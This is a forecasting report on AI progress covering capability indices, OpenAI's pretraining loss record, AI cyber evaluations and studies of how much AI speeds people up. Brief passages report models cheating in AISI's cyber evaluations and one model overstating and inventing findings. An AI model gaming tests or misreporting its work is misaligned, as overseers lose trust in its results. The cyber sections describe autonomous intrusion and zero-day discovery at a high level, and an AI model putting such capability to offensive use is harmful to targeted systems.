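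Epoch's public scores loosely fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5. If the second period ends one model earlier, at Claude Opus 4.8, the later pace drops to about 16 points a year. The size of Anthropic's speed-up, estimated from these scores, therefore depends heavily on one strong model, which is the same problem the Mythos jump creates.

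### Converting points into task lengths

As a rule of thumb, five points equal one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. That matches METR's estimate for models released since 2023.

The agreement is partly luck, because METR's figure covers both the slow period before September 2024 and the fast one after it, while the 14 points cover only the fast one. METR's January estimate for the trend since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months.

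The number of index points per doubling of the time horizon also seems to have changed. Epoch's scores and Lee's rounded 50% horizons imply that each doubling corresponded to five points between GPT-4 and o1, but only three between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and using the bottom of its interval would raise the second figure to about four.

Long extrapolations depend heavily on how many index points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon. Another two years at 14 points a year would multiply horizons by about 50 if they double every five points, and by about 650 if they double every three. Horizons inferred from the index are therefore much less certain than the index itself. Naam separately objects that they overstate the length of real research tasks a model can do.

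### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as part of a proposal that companies agree on limits to development. OpenAI measured all 13 on the same portion of its internal code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics that researchers had long worked on. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the three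 models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Those gains look small compared with the difference in what the models can do. Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could conceivably cause a burst of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

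METR analysed the record within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out OpenAI's newest internal model.

Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the resources used in training, would have predicted a gradual slowdown. A simple version is:

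loss = E + A × (computing power)^(−k)

E is a floor set by the randomness of the text, and researchers estimate the constants A and k from experiments. If computing power grows by the same factor each year, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by the same percentage each year, so loss falls by less each year. If the floor is 0.5 and the gap shrinks by 5% a year, loss would fall from GPT-4's 0.91 by 0.021 in the first year and by 0.018 in the fourth. A fall of 0.156 in one year, starting from 0.9, would close almost 40% of the gap. Steady growth in computing power can't produce a fall that large, so something else must have changed in 2026.

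### Catching up or speeding up

The most ordinary explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that the break coincides with a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. By most accounts, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and computing power in quick succession. gw considers this the explanation that any alternative has to improve on, and faults METR for leaving it out.

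The individual losses support gw. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. The slow average before 2026 combines a quick early fall with a long flat stretch. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Epoch dates a year apart. The pace since February 2026 is about twice that, which is much less surprising than a ratio of seven. If loss had fallen evenly from GPT-4's 0.91, reaching 0.76 in the second half of 2026, the pace would have been a little over 0.04 a year. That is slower than the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, much as scaling laws would predict.

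OpenAI's own account is similar. In a footnote to his post, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. He adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI has better information than outsiders, and giving automation the smaller role goes against its own argument that AI may soon transform pretraining, so its account deserves some weight.

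Some of the contrast may come from the measurement. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. A change of that kind, if uncorrected, would hide real improvement around 2024, making the early line too flat and the ratio of seven too high. It would not explain a fall among the 2026 models if they all share the newer tokenizer.

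The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. At a decline of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to the 0.68 to 0.70 window in about five or six months, while at 0.04 a year it would take a year and a half to two years. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) takes the record as proof that pretraining still has room to improve, a conclusion that holds under either explanation.

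### What loss leaves out

Loss measures the model before reinforcement learning, and much of the progress since 2024 came afterwards. On 4 December Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, by publishing the company's own loss curve and setting out why loss alone would make a poor limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's AECI:

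| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on a capability index, with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Scores for three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

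Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much ECI scores rise without improvements in pretraining loss, using open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result hardly changed with the kind of text used to measure loss. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, stopping all progress in loss would cut the pace of capability growth only by about half, and a sevenfold change in how fast loss falls would change that pace by far less than sevenfold.

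The timing of the trend changes supports the same conclusion. The index sped up in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Loss began to fall steeply in February 2026, but the record scores between then and September stayed close to the index's existing trend. The strongest pretrained models came after those scores, so the effect on the index may be delayed.

Loss figures from different companies are rarely comparable, because each company uses its own tokenizer and test data. But Microsoft used OpenAI's data and tokenizer to measure a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, which it said was close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

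### Do the units mean anything?

Gregory Lewis, writing as a contractor for the research group Forethought, argues that none of these measures can establish that AI ability is accelerating. Showing acceleration means comparing the sizes of improvements, which requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of ability. Benchmarks reliably show only which model is better, so parts of a scale can be stretched or squeezed without contradicting any result, as long as the models stay in the same order. For example, making each ECI point in the non-reasoning era 2.3 times as large removes the change of slope in 2024.

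Lewis's most vivid example is the 50% time horizon, which more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. If hours measured ability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Few people believe this, so hours need some conversion before they can represent ability. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in time horizons becomes roughly a straight line. Training loss has real units, but it measures prediction, and nobody knows how to convert prediction into ability.

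Lewis also offers a specific explanation of the 2024 break. Benchmark designers build tests that separate current models, and from 2024 they produced many new ones in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do well. In Epoch's fit, the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The index may therefore have shifted towards the new models' strengths just as those models appeared. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short software actions to longer tasks, and its trend bends near the point where models cross from one to the other. If Lewis is right, the two measures are distorted in the same way and do not confirm each other. WeirdML, a single test with a shallower slope, shows no bend, as this explanation would predict. Lewis considers the evidence far from conclusive, however, and Epoch's explanation of WeirdML fits the same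 facts.

The best reply is that forecasters don't need true units of ability. Relabelling a scale changes which curve looks straight, and so which one a forecaster is tempted to extend, but not when a model passes a given level. Epoch's test helps with that choice because it ranks curves by how well they predicted later scores. Even a trend that partly reflects benchmark designers' habits can be a sound guide to next year's scores, provided those habits last. It is a worse guide to milestones such as Automated Coder, which nobody has defined as a level on the index.

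Some comparisons of pace don't depend on the scale's units. OpenAI's best score took eight and a half months to go from 150 to 161.7, and Anthropic's later covered at least the same range in six and a half months. Anthropic would still be faster if parts of the scale were stretched or compressed, although following another company may be easier than leading. This method can't show that the frontier itself sped up, because the frontier crosses each range of scores only once.

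Lewis's explanation of the 2024 break applies least to the 2026 fall in loss, because OpenAI measured every model on the same text and new benchmarks could not have distorted the scale. Pachocki also expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as loss nears its floor. If he is right, converting loss into ability would make the recent acceleration larger, and the main reason to doubt it would be that OpenAI may have been working through a backlog.

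## Cyber: timed tasks, simulated networks and flaws found in real software

Security work suits reinforcement learning almost as well as coding does, because software can usually check whether an attempt to break into a system worked. Researchers measure models' progress in security by giving them short problems that human specialists have been timed on, testing them on simulated company networks, and asking them to look for flaws in real software. Much of the evidence from timed problems and simulated networks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023.

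### Tasks timed against specialists

AISI measures time horizons much as METR does, but usually quotes them at 80% success. For example, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would complete four in five tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

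In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for models released since late 2024. Two models that followed in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Dropping any single model leaves the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one of them. The top of the scale is much less reliable, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 completed five of them, so AISI's suite ran out of hard tasks at about the same time as METR's.

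Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, applied METR's method independently. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, reports that the study used 291 tasks and that ten offensive security professionals helped set the human times. The best models tested, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above the study's trend lines.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth a year |
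|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The studies differ much less on how fast time horizons are growing than on how long they are. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), a research note that its author calls rough, found a doubling time of about five months but put the best 50% horizon in July 2025 at only six minutes. Going from six minutes to Lyptus' three hours by February 2026 would have taken five doublings in seven months, far faster growth than any of these studies found. The tasks or the human times must differ considerably between the studies.

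AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon on software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since the first reasoning models. Cyber ability therefore seems to be growing at about the same rate as coding ability. The two estimates are only partly independent, because METR's suite contains some cybersecurity tasks and the two organisations test many of the same models.

### How much the token limit hides

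All of AISI's estimates above come from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. The limit keeps old and new models comparable. Without it, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

The token limit affects the measured pace of progress as well as the level. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, raised the limit to 50 million tokens, and the longest horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. If the same correction applied to the whole trend since late 2024, a doubling time of 4.7 months would fall to about 2.9 months.

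This happens because longer tasks use more tokens. The number of tokens a model needs grows as the time a human takes to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which only the newest models could have finished. Lyptus had the same problem. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million increased a horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

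The figures at the higher token limit are the better guide for forecasting what models can do, because 50 million tokens cost little. At Anthropic's list prices, 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost AISI's testers roughly $85. But the 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 2-hour one, because it exceeds the length of the longest task AISI reported having in May. Cheating also causes an error in the other direction, as in METR's tests. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

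### Simulated company networks

A short task tests one skill, while a real intrusion needs dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can carry out a full intrusion, AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and an attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first foothold to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Models get up to 100 million tokens per attempt and are scored on how far they get.

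Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports three completions in ten attempts in April 2026. In July, a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), compared the leading US models with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

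| Model | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
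| Best US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* names OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the summer's best performer, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

With only ten attempts per version, three completions are compatible with a true success rate of about 11% to 60%, and six with 31% to 83%, so the apparent doubling between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation because the later version also did better on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never completed it, while the later version completed it in three of ten attempts. The best measured performance therefore improved noticeably within about a month, without a new model release.

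The security company Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, has its own set of multi-stage scenarios. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of them in February 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. Tests by two organisations thus show models going from no completions to completing most attempts within about half a year, a change that a doubling time doesn't convey very well.

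The Last Ones is now close to saturated, and it is easier than a real company's network. UK AISI and CAISI list the main differences. The network has no active defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers included a route that works, and the model starts with access to the network. The American models also ran with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't do. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

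It is unclear how much the lack of defenders in these simulations matters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the security company Mandiant's finding that in 2025 intruders spent a median of 14 days inside a network before anyone detected them. An operation that takes an expert 20 hours fits easily into that time. But many of those intruders were presumably trying to avoid detection, which the simulations give a model no reason to do. The best direct evidence is Irregular's separate test of evasion, on which Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was far ahead on nearly everything else. AISI is building networks with active monitoring and real-time response, and results from those would be much better evidence about defended targets than another high score on the current networks.

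### Flaws in real software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and, because of its ability to attack systems, gave it only to vetted partners under a programme named Project Glasswing. *Hephaestus* (2026), a paper on automating cybersecurity research, cites later reports that the model found defects in widely used software on a large scale. A company's decision to hold a model back reflects its caution as well as the model's ability, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of pace. By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, which no model had done before Mythos Preview, and this is more informative than the restriction.

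Irregular's FrontierCyber gives a more direct measure. Its 226 challenges use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some require a zero-day, a flaw previously unknown to the software's makers, and others depend on a known flaw in a realistic setup. Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
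| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels below the elite level are a poor guide to how hard a challenge is for models. The overall jump from 15% to 38% deserves more weight than the gains within each level. The seven elite challenges are too few to show how far away the next level is.

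Astra also found several zero-days that Sol had missed. The discoveries Irregular describes include a flaw in the latest version of a widely used open-source database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device that let an app change or delete text messages it was only allowed to read.

Older public tests of exploit development have become less useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. OpenAI suspects the score is too high because Astra had probably seen material about some of the old flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra also found two zero-days during this test and still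 did much better than Sol, so memory may explain some of the perfect score but not most of the improvement.

OpenAI's experts also gave Astra real, hardened targets and supervised it only for safety, offering no ideas. Astra compromised a browser build after 29 hours, but that build lacked some of the official release's protections. Adapting the work to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also found new flaws in an operating system and gained full control from an ordinary account within 12 hours.

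These results led OpenAI to formally change how it classifies its models. Under its safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber ability if it can develop working zero-day exploits in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had, and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

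In Irregular's tests, Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, which is hard to reconcile with the classification. Part of the difference may be that OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. The two sets of tests also used different targets. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system in detail. This is strong evidence that Astra can sometimes break into hardened software, but fairly weak evidence that it can break into "many" such systems. The classification involved judgement, so forecasters should be careful about treating its date as the date on which a clear line was crossed.

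### From finding a flaw to causing harm

Finding flaws is probably the fastest-moving part, because a model can search many programs in parallel and check each suspicion by running the code. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is harder. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench by making partial progress on its tasks, but it did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on any of the 41. The best US models in the same assessment reached it on an average of 20 tasks. Even a working exploit may not be enough for a complete attack. Astra broke into a browser's script engine in Irregular's tests, but the testers had turned off another layer of protection, and a complete attack on an ordinary setup would have needed a second flaw.

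Harm also depends on things that capability tests don't measure, such as whether somebody wants to use the exploit, whether the victim notices, and whether a fix arrives first. Documented misuse lags behind the test results. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds that until 2025, documented malicious use was mostly assistance with things like deceptive messages, translation and research on targets. It also describes a model that regularly overstated and invented findings, so its operators had to check its work, and calls this a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous operations. Better models may remove that obstacle, but high scores on tests that verify each success automatically don't show that they have, because the scoring program rejects false claims that operators would otherwise have to catch themselves.

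Harm can grow even if frontier models stop improving. In RAND's experiments, novices and technical users struggled with the harder security puzzles when they had chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that by June 2026, people with no expertise could solve all of them with an AI agent. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who studied 832 accounts at Anthropic linked to malicious activity, question whether an attacker's technical sophistication is still a good sign of how dangerous they are. RAND adds that tests of attack alone don't measure how much AI helps defenders. The same flaw report can lead to an exploit or a fix, and how quickly organisations install fixes depends on their staff and procedures.

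### Cyber capability in 2027 and 2028

AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, but extending it shows how much future time horizons depend on the pace of growth. The table starts from the 14-hour horizon at 80% success and assumes this was the frontier in July 2026. The last row uses a trend 60% steeper than AISI's February trend, as the higher token limit suggests.

| Doubling time | December 2027 | December 2028 |
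|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 60 hours (a week and a half of work) | 170 hours (a month) |
| 4.7 months | 170 hours (a month) | 1,000 hours (half a year) |
| 2.9 months | 800 hours (20 weeks) | 14,000 hours (seven years) |

The middle row seems the most defensible for the end of 2027. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra all suggest that the 8-month figure is out of date. The fastest row is based on about a year of models and a horizon beyond the range of the tasks. By the end of 2028 the rows differ by a factor of more than 80, and the bottom figure should be read as little more than a forecast that a model could do any task of this type that a specialist could.

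Longer tasks would also need far more tokens. AISI's power law implies 17 to 57 times as many for an 800-hour task as for a 14-hour one, or roughly one to three billion if the 14-hour task used the full 50 million. That would cost about $700 to $2,400 at Opus 4.6's price, so cost alone would not hold back a well-funded group. It would make testing harder, though, because evaluators need many attempts on many tasks. Newer models may also need fewer tokens. Astra used about a quarter as many as Sol on one set of reverse-engineering problems and solved more of them.

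The date when open-weight models match today's closed ones matters more for misuse, because developers can't monitor an open-weight model's users or withdraw the model after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. An open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027 at the shorter lag, or between March and July at the longer one. AISI cautions that the recent lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce the jump that began with Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 hadn't fully done so by July 2026, when it averaged five fewer steps on The Last Ones than Mythos Preview had in April. A match in the first half of 2027 is plausible but could easily come later.

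Defenders also care about how soon after a flaw is published attackers first use it. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) finds that the average time fell from 3.9 years for flaws published in 2018 to five days for those published in 2026. It projects a median of one day in 2026 and one hour in 2030, which at a steady rate of decline would mean about 11 hours in 2027 and 5 hours in 2028. These figures are probably too low, because a flaw published in 2026 can only count if attackers have already used it, so the slow cases are missing from the recent data. The series is also a poor measure of AI's contribution, because it starts seven years before any model could complete an expert-level task in AISI's tests.

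## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds people up

Uplift is how much AI speeds people up, whereas time horizons, index scores and cyber tests measure what models can do by themselves. It matters to forecasts because some of the people using AI build the next models. If AI keeps making them faster, a forecast that extends today's pace gives dates that are too late.

### What a speed-up means

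A claim that AI makes people four times as productive can mean several things. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a Redwood Research post about a claim Anthropic made in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt uses a strict definition that he calls serial labour acceleration. A company reaches 4x on this measure if its AI is as valuable to it as having all its technical staff work four times as fast. The extra speed has to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. Having four times as many staff would be worth much less.

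A looser measure is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can give a far higher number, because people with AI take on jobs they would never have done by hand. If AI takes ten minutes to write a script that would have taken a person a day, that counts as a huge speed-up even if the script was of little use. The share of code that AI writes is even harder to convert into a speed-up.

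Large gains on some tasks also shrink when other tasks stay slow. Suppose a job takes ten hours, half of it coding, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest still takes five hours, so the job takes 5.5 hours and goes 1.8 times as fast. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is the speed-up on that share. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast. For the whole job to go four times as fast, AI would have to make 83% of it ten times faster. The formula holds only if people keep doing the same mix of work. They can do somewhat better by changing the mix, for example by quickly testing an idea they would once have debated for a week.

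### METR's randomised trials

METR ran the best-known experiment on how much AI speeds people up in early 2025, with models that are now long out of date. It recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the procedure. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

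Tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. According to METR's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

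The slowdown is weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 affect people's speed. But the developers also thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when the real figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. That mistake still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's own estimates.

In February, METR (2026) published the results of a second trial, which it began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Over more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, which means they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include no effect, running from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

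These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Timing was also unreliable, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

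As a hypothetical example, if the returning developers held back 30% of their work, measured by the time it would take without AI, and AI made that part five times as fast, their true speed-up would be about 1.6 instead of 1.2. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for large gains among the tasks that developers did submit. The speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time. This suggests that their expectations were only a rough guide, but it can't show how much AI sped up the tasks they withheld. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the trial method unreliable for current tools.

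### Field studies

Researchers can avoid refusals by studying people who already use AI at work, but then they lose random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests, or proposed code changes, per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

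AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is 1.46x. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, give about 1.14x and 1.18x, and neither is significant at the 5% level. The researchers think the stricter methods attribute too much of the steep rise in early 2026 to changes over time that are unrelated to AI. They are confident that AI raised output but unsure by how much.

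Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and twice its pre-AI level after nine. Developers gained practice and models improved over the same months, so it is unclear how much each contributed to this growth. The effect was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%).

There is little sign that developers padded the count to meet the public target, for instance by splitting one change into several, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Nobody measured the value of the extra code. Each reviewer handled twice as many changes, and the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as AI reviewers took over, but the share that developers later had to undo did not rise. The company gave its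 staff unlimited access to AI tools, so He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined later stages of development, up to finished software. It matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table compares developers' activity after adopting all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone) with activity without them.

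| Measure | Activity compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, while releases rose 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps in their first three months.

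They explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as review and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. For example, if the two have equal weight in a stage and human effort stays fixed, unlimited AI output would raise that stage's output by only 26%. The limit can change if AI also takes over later steps, as it did with code review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

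An AI laboratory has different bottlenecks. It can benefit from a research tool without waiting for customers to adopt it, but its researchers have to wait for experiments and decide which ones to run. The 30% increase in releases is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Still, 17 times as much code came with only 1.3 times as many releases, which is a strong reason to distrust any estimate based only on the amount of code.

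### What people report about themselves

Self-reported gains are higher. In a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found in May that the median respondent thought AI had made them 3 times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. On one version of the question, the median gain in value was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR's first trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, though among different people. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

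Anthropic's staff report much larger gains, and their estimates have risen quickly. In a February 2026 survey of 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or 2x. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15% to 20%. The April figure for Mythos Preview was about 4x. The 12x reported in October came from informal Slack polls and, according to The Indian Express, was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

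METR considers the October polls very weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR objects that staff put little effort into their answers and that gains for individuals don't add up to the same gain for the company. METR had made more detailed criticisms of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had used that survey to argue that its models could not yet automate research, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

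The rise in these figures is somewhat better evidence than their level, because if staff exaggerate by the same factor each time, the factor cancels out when polls are compared. But the polls differed in wording and in who answered. Staff were also judging a new model each time, when they remembered the tasks it had just made easy better than the ones that were still slow.

### What a 4x uplift would imply

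Greenblatt didn't believe the April figure, but said it would radically change his forecast if true. His median for Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3, and his median for parity from five years to 2.5. Most of that change would come from learning that models were already closer to the milestones than he had thought, and less from the faster progress itself.

To convert uplift into progress, Redwood Research uses two steps:

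research speed = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment computing power)^0.45

progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

The second step allows for the roughly one third of progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With computing power unchanged, a labour speed-up of 4x makes research about 2.15 times as fast and progress about 1.75 times as fast. Greenblatt is unsure about the exponent on labour. With the same speed-up, progress would be 1.3 times as fast if the exponent were 0.3 and 2.1 times as fast if it were 0.7.

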